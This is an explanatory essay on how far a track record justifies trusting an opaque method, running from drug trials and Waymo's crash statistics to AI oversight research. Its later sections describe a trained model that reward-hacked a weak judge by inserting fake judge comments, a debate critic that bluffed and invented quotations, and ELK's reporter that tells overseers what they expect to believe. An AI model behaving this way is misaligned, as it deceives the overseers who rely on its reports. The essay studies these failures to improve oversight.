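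An explanation can mislead. Irregular heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and patients who have them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress irregular beats. A trial then randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Doctors had a plausible mechanism, and they could see the irregular beats disappear in their own patients. When patients died, doctors could reasonably blame the heart disease, because they couldn't see how many would have lived without the drug.

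A record of use can be especially misleading for a learned predictor, because past treatment affects the data it learns from. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and found that asthma seemed to lower the risk. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The prediction was accurate as long as hospitals kept doing this, but a hospital that used it to send those patients home would have put them in danger.

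In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published such a trial of Epic's sepsis alarm, with 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. For about half of them, staff saw a warning in the patient's record and the department's pharmacist also got a notice. These patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

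This result is compatible with the Michigan study. Wong and his colleagues measured how well the score separated patients with sepsis from those without it, whereas the Cleveland trial measured whether patients did better when staff saw the warning. However accurate an alarm is, its benefit depends on whether staff act on it, so a mediocre one may still help if it prompts a pharmacist to act sooner.

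The Cleveland trial was small and took place in one department, so its result may not hold elsewhere. Drug trials have that limitation too, but a lithium tablet has the same ingredient in every hospital and every year. A hospital that retrains the sepsis alarm on its own patients will be using a model that was not in the trial.

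## Driverless cars and how long a record must be

Hospital staff can find out within days that a sepsis alarm missed a patient. A driverless car's worst failure is a fatal crash, and human drivers in the United States drive about 92 million miles for each person killed. A company could therefore run its cars a very long way without a death and still not know whether they are safer than human drivers.

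### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of p. The usual standard is to rule out any value that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that remains is the one for which

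(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The post office clerks found no mistakes in 10,000 envelopes, so if those envelopes were typical, they could be 95 per cent confident that the program misreads fewer than about 3 in 10,000.

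*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does this calculation for cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its death rate is no higher, a driverless car would have to go 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

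Most cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers would fail this test. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a car exactly as safe as they are has a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. A car that is 20 per cent safer has a 9 per cent chance. A company can allow for some deaths by driving further, but it would need about 435 million miles if there were one death, or 578 million if there were two.

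Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car must go to show that it is better than people. If H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's, the distance is roughly

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(H − λ))².

With 1.645, a car no safer than human drivers has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, and with 0.842, a safer car has an 80 per cent chance of passing. For a car that is 20 per cent safer, n is about 11 billion miles. For one that is 5 per cent safer, it is 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates. A car that prevented four deaths in five would need far fewer miles. It would have an 87 per cent chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers.

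Waiting for such evidence also puts people at risk, because keeping a safer car off the road leaves them exposed to human drivers. Kalra and Paddock note that car makers sometimes accept 50 per cent confidence for components. By that standard, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in thirty years. By the 3/n rule, showing that an airliner meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

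In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running at once, 10,000 copies of it would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

Fixing faults as they appear can take far too long to make a program reliable enough, because common faults tend to show up first and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli projected the rate of improvement forward using data from an earlier experiment, in which six fixes had brought one program's failures down to fewer than one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

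Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. Let λ be its unknown number of failures per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose the observer knows nothing else and starts by treating every value of λ as equally likely. The clean run then gives each value a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀), where the factor t₀ makes the weights add up to 1. The chance of surviving another t hours is

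∫₀^∞ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, this is ½. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have already watched a billion failure-free hours.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they also consider an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from whatever justified that earlier belief.

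### Waymo's record

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a taxi service without drivers in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had gone 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
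|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the benchmark. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with a predicted 58. Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large.

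The benchmark takes several steps to build, however, and could be wrong. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a typical crash involves nearly two vehicles and Waymo's figure includes only its own. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury rate because, by a federal estimate, police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about three quarters lower.

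Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study using these methods in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the study's main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has since made its own comparison, covering about 50 million miles. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers would not, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent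 in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

San Francisco ranks first in Waymo's own figures, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two studies measured different outcomes there, so they don't contradict each other, but the size of Waymo's advantage depends on which outcome is counted. Even the IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

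Another limitation is that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is involved in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, so beating the average is easier than beating a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says that it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### What the miles don't yet show about deaths

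Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate, human drivers would have averaged about three deaths over the same distance. *Data*, an article on tucson.com, describes one death involving a Waymo, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road and was killed by another car. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human rate includes such deaths too. Waymo's cars would have to drive about 435 million miles with only that one death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. The national rate is a rough standard here, because it includes freeways and country roads.

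In an earlier update, Waymo said it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, it would reach 578 million miles in about a year and a half, but reaching 11 billion would take more than fifty years. Waymo will therefore learn fairly soon whether its cars prevent most deaths, but if they prevent only a fifth, it may never learn that from driving alone.

The large fall in serious injuries is already some evidence about deaths. People often die in crashes that involve speeding or drink, and Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. But this evidence is indirect, because the cars could also have failures of their own that rarely injure anyone but are fatal when they do.

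### Same roads, same software

The 3/n rule treats every mile as an independent trial, but cars that share software can share a fault. Suppose some unusual weather would make every car in a city misjudge its braking. A fleet that drives 10 million miles in 100 days has been tested in only 100 days of weather. If nothing went wrong, the rule excludes only dangerous weather that occurs on more than about 3% of days, no matter how many cars were driving.

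A driving record is also good evidence only about conditions like those in which it was collected. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record is little evidence about driving in it. This is the problem of distribution shift again. Waymo itself has acted on concerns that evidently didn't come from its crash record in Phoenix. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handled construction sites, although *Data* found no reported crash of that kind there.

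The software has changed. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for reliable comparisons. It points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how many crashes Waymo's service has prevented so far, but a passenger today depends on the current release.

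Suppose Waymo released new software every six weeks, and each release drove about 24 million miles before being replaced. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance, so it would soon be clear if a release was no better than people. But even if nobody died, the 3/n rule would show only that the release caused fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than eleven times the human rate.

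Earlier miles therefore count in favour of a new release only if there is reason to think that the update did no serious harm. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and that anyone relying on operation alone can be sure of a fix only after running the software for a long time. They found evidence in some large systems that, after many fixes, the next was as likely to make the program worse as better.

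### Evidence from before the car drove

Before a driverless car goes on the road, engineers review its design and test it in simulation and on closed tracks. This evidence can shorten the road record they need.

Suppose a new car is either safe, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, with 2. Every 100 million miles without a death multiplies the odds that it is safe by e^1.8, or about 6. Someone who starts at even odds needs about 255 million miles without a death to become 99 per cent confident that it is safe. If design evidence has already made them 90 per cent confident, they need only 133 million. But if that evidence was worthless and they should have stayed at even odds, the chance that the car is dangerous after 133 million miles is still 8 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent they believe.

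A co-author of a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work makes a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. No company would develop a car without taking precautions, so it makes sense to ask what driving adds to the confidence people already had. But their final confidence depends heavily on how much confidence they could justify at the start.

Good evidence of this kind is harder to get for software than for a bridge. If a bridge holds 40 tonnes, engineers can expect it to hold 20. A program can work on two similar inputs and fail on one between them, so passing an extreme test doesn't guarantee that it will pass milder ones. A backup program helps, but less than it would if the two programs failed independently. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 uses would then fail together once in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini report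 experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for any program. Britain's nuclear guidelines at the time didn't let anyone assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate safety systems.

Waymo has tested its software on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only a computer would make.

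Waymo brings such evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The company has an interest in the conclusion, so outsiders should trust the argument much more if someone with access to the tests and no stake in the launch has tried to find fault with it. That person would also have to judge whether the simulations resemble real roads and whether an update is small enough for the miles driven before it to still count. Waymo says outside auditors have examined its remote assistance programme, in which people help cars that meet a confusing situation, but that audit doesn't show how well the cars drive the rest of the time.

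Outsiders can also check how earlier safety cases turned out. If Waymo approves a release that then has few injury crashes, the approval process has succeeded, and that process may change less than the software does. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a process by its results. After n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no other evidence should give the next attempt an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After 30 good releases, that is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. The formula assumes that the next release resembles the last 30. "Good" here can refer only to injuries, because no single release covers enough miles to show how often it causes deaths.

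## An overseer facing a program that works for no known reason

*Towards formalizing universality* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is about programs whose most important answers nobody will ever check, whereas a company that runs driverless cars at least finds out when they crash. Christiano imagined someone searching through simple programs for one that predicts known answers well, much as engineers do to produce any learned method, and then using that program on questions whose answers nobody knows.

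He asked what an overseer should make of the program. The search picked this program because it works, so its calculations probably contain accurate information about the world. An overseer who ignores that information because nobody can justify it may seem cautious, but she will lack information that the system uses. If the program produces a computer design with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take over the computer, she may approve the design because she can't see the flaw.

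### Knowing at least as much as the program

Christiano's standard is that the overseer should be better informed than the program. He uses a program's "beliefs" to mean the information about the world that someone could reasonably infer from what it does, without assuming that it has a mind. For example, a person could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is playing to win, and infer how much it values a pawn. Two people might infer different beliefs from the same program, so he wants the overseer to do at least as well as every reasonable interpretation.

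He couldn't require her to be more accurate on every question, because even a bad program sometimes makes a lucky guess. He instead asked whom a third person, here called the judge, would trust. Write 𝔼 for the judge's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the program's. The overseer's beliefs *dominate* the program's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

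𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The overseer's beliefs dominate if, whatever the judge learns about what the overseer and the program believe, his best estimate of X is what he expects the overseer's estimate to be. Suppose the judge learns that the overseer gives rain a 30 per cent chance and the program gives it 80 per cent. If the overseer's beliefs dominate, the judge will say 30 per cent. If he would say 40, he must think the program has picked up something the overseer missed.

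The judge's trust can depend on how a program reached its answer as well as on the answer itself. For example, one program might calculate a number carefully, while another might contain the same number as a wild guess.

No single overseer could dominate every program, since someone could always write a more sophisticated program. Christiano therefore lets her resources grow with the program's complexity, and hopes that she needs only slightly more than the program uses. If she can dominate every program this way, he calls her *ascription universal*. He pictured the overseer mainly as a procedure, such as a debate between two AI systems with a human judge, or a person who can pass parts of a question to many copies of herself.

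### Four kinds of program

The easiest case is a program that makes ordinary deductions from unexplained axioms. Its axioms might include the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions and check how well the axioms predict the known answers. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the claim about Bob is true, but the recorded games are 1,000 times more likely if it is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds become about 10 to 1 in its favour. She can then use the claim to work out new answers herself. Set theorists who accept an axiom because of its consequences reason similarly.

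Christiano next considers a program that answers questions by simulating physics. The overseer can accept the physics because it predicts the known answers, just as she accepted the claim about Bob. But if the program simulates Alice and Bob in a room, atom by atom, the simulation may contain a lot of information about them in a form she can't read. She needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links arrangements of atoms to ordinary facts such as where Alice is standing. A good one will explain things she already knows about people and rooms, which is evidence for it. Christiano hoped that finding the link would not be much harder than finding the physics.

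His third program reasons in a way that no person would. It predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a square table of numbers. Each row and its matching column stand for a statement that is either true or false. The entry in row i and column j is supposed to be the chance that statements i and j are both true. The program considers only tables that obey certain rules of probability. For example, if statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3, the chance of 1 and 2 can't exceed the chance of 1 and 3. The program picks the remaining table with the largest *determinant*, a number calculated from all the entries, and reads its forecast from one corner of that table.

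A tiny version gives sensible results. Suppose one statement is certainly true and another has an unknown chance p. The table has rows (1, p) and (p, p), and its determinant is p − p², which is largest when p is ½. If we add a third statement that implies the uncertain one, maximizing the determinant gives the new statement a chance of ⅓ and the uncertain one a chance of ⅔, as if the three remaining possibilities were equally likely. But this hardly explains why a table with thousands of rows would forecast the stock market.

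Christiano thought one could give a kind of argument that the method should work. But finding the argument might be much harder than finding the program, and an understandable version might be much longer than the program. He also suspected that many good methods have no clear argument for them. An overseer therefore has to be able to trust such a method because it has worked in practice.

She can easily learn from the record that the forecasts are good. The rest of the table is harder to interpret because nobody has told her what the rows stand for, though they may contain accurate information about interest rates or a failing bank. Christiano suggests that she look for a reading of the rows that makes sense of the program's rules. She could then suppose either that the method happens to forecast well when read this way, or that real situations tend to have tables with large determinants.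 The second idea explains both the rules and the good forecasts, so it may be simpler overall. Christiano calls this speculative, and it depends on a careful reasoner finding the right explanation simpler than the wrong ones.

The last case is a program in which one process designs another. People often trust a method with little or no record because they trust the reasoning behind it. For example, they can trust an automated mathematician without a long run of successes if it accepts only proofs that pass a proof checker. If an overseer has all the information the designing process has, she also has its reasoning for why the new process should work. She can then use that reasoning when she begins to oversee the new process.

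Christiano was tentatively optimistic about programs that design other programs, and much more worried about opaque ones that "just work". When a program has a designer, the overseer can try to recover the designer's reasons. An opaque one may have no such reasons behind it, so she has to guess why it works.

### Whose trust counts

Several commenters on Christiano's post objected that the definition depends on the judge. It fails if the judge knows something the overseer doesn't. One commenter gave the example of a random number the judge has just thought of. The overseer can't know the number, so the judge won't adopt her estimate of it, however well informed she is about everything else.

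The commenter suggested requiring only that, once the judge has heard the overseer's estimate, further information about the two sets of beliefs shouldn't change his mind:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Christiano replied with a counterexample, which is easier to follow with boxes. Suppose the overseer knows that one box contains £10 and another £20, and the judge has secretly chosen the £20 box. She doesn't know which box he chose, so she estimates that it contains £15. If he then learns what she believes about each box, he will say £20. The further information changes his mind, so the new condition fails too.

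The same difficulty arises when people disagree about who is well informed. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows. Engineers at Google might be satisfied that their AI serves its users well, but a user with different beliefs might reasonably disagree.

The problem is worse if the overseer has to be protected. A person shown strange or manipulative material may judge badly, so Christiano wanted to limit what the people in his procedures could see. But that also cuts them off from some of what they know, and the procedure will then look universal only to a judge who knows less than we do. A commenter asked why anyone should trust such a judge. Christiano answered that you should be fairly happy if he could convince you that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry.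 This seems right if the danger has nothing to do with chemistry, but it is little comfort if the AI is designing drugs. Christiano agreed that a better definition wouldn't lead to such claims.

Another commenter doubted that anyone can work out a program's beliefs from its outputs, and had argued elsewhere that nobody can work out preferences this way. Christiano answered that he doesn't need to find the program's real beliefs, because the overseer has to do better than every reasonable interpretation of them. Silly interpretations do no harm, since inaccurate beliefs are easy to beat. However, he never defined "reasonable", which he called the biggest source of informality in his proposal.

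An overseer who meets the standard has the judge's trust, but she may still be wrong. Christiano thought the judge's trust was enough, since people who study AI safety do so because they expect something bad to happen, and a judge who trusts the overseer has no particular reason to expect it. The judge must also keep trusting her after learning anything he might learn about the two sets of beliefs, which is more than ordinary confidence requires. But an ignorant judge could still misinterpret that information.

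### What a thousand answers leave open

The numbers in this example are invented, because Christiano gave no figures for how strongly a record supports a program. Suppose a program takes 200 bits to describe and gets 90 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right.

Without the program, writing down the 1,000 correct answers takes 1,000 bits. With the program, one needs to record only where it goes wrong, which takes about

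−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

per answer, or 469 bits in all. The program therefore saves 531 bits. Describing it costs 200, which leaves 331. Each bit is worth a factor of two in the odds, so the answers favour the program over chance by about 2³³¹ to 1, a number with 100 digits.

The program's 200-bit length also lets the overseer account for the search that found it. There are about 2²⁰⁰ programs of that length, and a program that guessed would have at most a 1 in 2⁵³¹ chance of getting 900 answers right. Even a search that tried all of them would almost certainly not have found one that got 900 right by guessing.

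A rival hypothesis is that the program is right 90 per cent of the time on questions people can check, and no better than a coin toss on the rest. It makes the same prediction about the 1,000 answers, so it also saves 531 bits. A million more checked answers would favour both hypotheses equally.

An overseer can choose between the two explanations only by how simple, and so how plausible, each was to begin with. If the rival's exception for uncheckable questions takes an extra 10 bits to state, the odds against the rival are 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. Those odds seem reasonable for photographs of dogs, because whether anyone has labelled a photograph has little to do with what is in it. They are less clearly reasonable when people can check only the easy questions, or when training rewards answers that people believe rather than true ones.

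### Getting a model to report what it knows

Simplicity may even favour the wrong hypothesis. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a computer-controlled vault that protects a diamond. A trained model predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the computer picks a sequence after which the diamond looks safe. Some of these sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the model must contain information about the tampering.

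The owners could train an extra part of the model, called the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Christiano and his colleagues describe two possible reporters. The *direct translator* puts the model's own information into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the training cases, so they score the same. If a thief later steals the diamond and fakes the video in a way no person could notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people made mistakes in the training answers, the simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

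The report considers several ways of getting better training data:

- One person could try to trick the others and then say what really happened. She might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software that the others didn't think to look for. But a reporter could simulate an observer who checks all hundred.
- AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But training may find useful patterns much more cheaply than anyone could explain them. A network that predicts how proteins fold, for example, might cost far less to train than one that can also say why.
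- People could adopt the model's own way of representing the world. But it may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

Christiano and his colleagues concluded that better data wouldn't be enough, and that training would also have to favour the translator in another way. Preferring simpler reporters could backfire. The simulator needs only a description of how people reason, while the translator has to connect human ideas with whatever the model uses. That connection could take longer to describe as the model gets stranger. If the simulator were 50 bits shorter than the translator, a preference for simplicity would favour it by 2⁵⁰ to 1.

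The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change more when the model's internal state changes. A bad reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the things a person might believe.

These are worst-case arguments, because ARC rejects a training method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, even an unlikely one. The counterexamples therefore show that nobody has a method that is guaranteed to work, but not how often a real model would end up with the wrong reporter.

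### Breaking an answer into pieces people can check

Another approach is to make more answers checkable. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large piece of software and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. They argue over smaller and smaller steps until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

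A dishonest model can spoil this by breaking its argument into pieces that are too hard for anyone to check. Its opponent may know that the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. In the version by Brown-Cohen and his colleagues, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each piece is to be true, and the first model has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, the first model loses. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

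*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version with a stronger guarantee. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because 66 of the 99 papers on the subject support it, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than 1 in 4 chance of catching her. If she had said that only 50 papers support it, one miscounted paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

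If Alice supports each paper with a similar argument, and this continues for five levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything could mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. In the earlier version, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's.

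This saving is available only for arguments that still hold despite a few errors. A proof with 99 essential steps doesn't qualify, because one false step invalidates it. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules can do substantially better if it uses human judgements only as yes-or-no answers and assumes nothing about how people reach them. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers the last small question correctly.

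Judges' mistakes could matter a great deal in training. In Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, the debaters have to learn what convinces the judge as they go. In ordinary learning from examples, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake. In some debates, each wrong verdict can add many more, and in the worst cases the number added is proportional to the maximum number of mistakes the debaters would make with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues also point out that training may never find a winning strategy even if there is one. They describe cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, but cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

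### Weak judges and strong models

Experiments give debate some support. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, weaker model judged whether each solution was correct, and the stronger model was rewarded for convincing it. When the stronger model worked alone, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy first rose and then fell. It had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, for instance by adding fake comments from the judge. About 60 per cent of the way through training, it was doing this almost every time.

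In other runs, a copy of the stronger model criticised each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and stayed near the peak. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the extra two points, because people who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

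The critic could write at most 150 words. Without a limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Researchers told it to admit when a solution was correct, but it learned to find fault anyway because training rewarded that. When they made the judge weaker, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, although letting the first model reply helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think models will usually learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

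The researchers who tested debate on mathematics problems knew the correct answers and used them to measure whether debate was working. Someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't do this, and has to assume that debate works as well there as it did on mathematics problems. Christiano's overseer has to make the same assumption about her program.

A simpler alternative is *weak-to-strong supervision*, in which a strong model learns directly from a weaker one's answers. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found that the strong model usually did better than its supervisor, apparently because it already had much of the ability that the supervisor's answers were meant to teach. But it could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, much as ARC's human simulator would.

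Whether debate helps seems to depend on the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also tested human judges, collecting 507 judgements about little-known developments in science and technology. People chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy clearly improved, from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards, though guessing would have given 50 per cent. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell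 from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be chance.

Other people in the study questioned a single AI that argued for one of the two statements. This didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. But the comparison may underrate the single AI, because the researchers made it defend the false statement half the time. Elasky and colleagues think a fairer test would let it argue for the answer it favours.

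Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

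## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

A reader with enough time can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, so mathematics should be one of the safer fields in which to use an opaque method. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. Nobody could check that many quickly, so mathematicians had to decide how far to trust the unchecked proofs.

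### The release and its first corrections

The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results. One claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard for computers to solve even approximately. Another claims to prove a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis that would still go far beyond anything mathematicians had proved. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant.

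OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company warned that some of the other results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae says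 outside experts found the sign error.

Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, thought seven were relevant, and found only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones. At the end of November Infobae mentioned only three withdrawals, although it cited an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee saying OpenAI had corrected other manuscripts whose errors invalidated their conclusions. The short list of known errors is weak evidence that the other manuscripts are correct, because few people have looked for errors and nobody seems to have checked a random sample.

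### What a Lean check establishes

To formalise a theorem, a person or a model writes its statement and proof in Lean's exact language. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from Lean's axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts a proof that has no gaps and adds no axioms, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Like those of ZFC, these axioms have no consistency proof that would convince someone who doubted them. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so accepting the proof no longer depends on the model's track record.

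The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's subtraction on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … gives 0 − 1 = 0, so a formula that looks ordinary may mean something unexpected when the usual result would be negative. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. For example, every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

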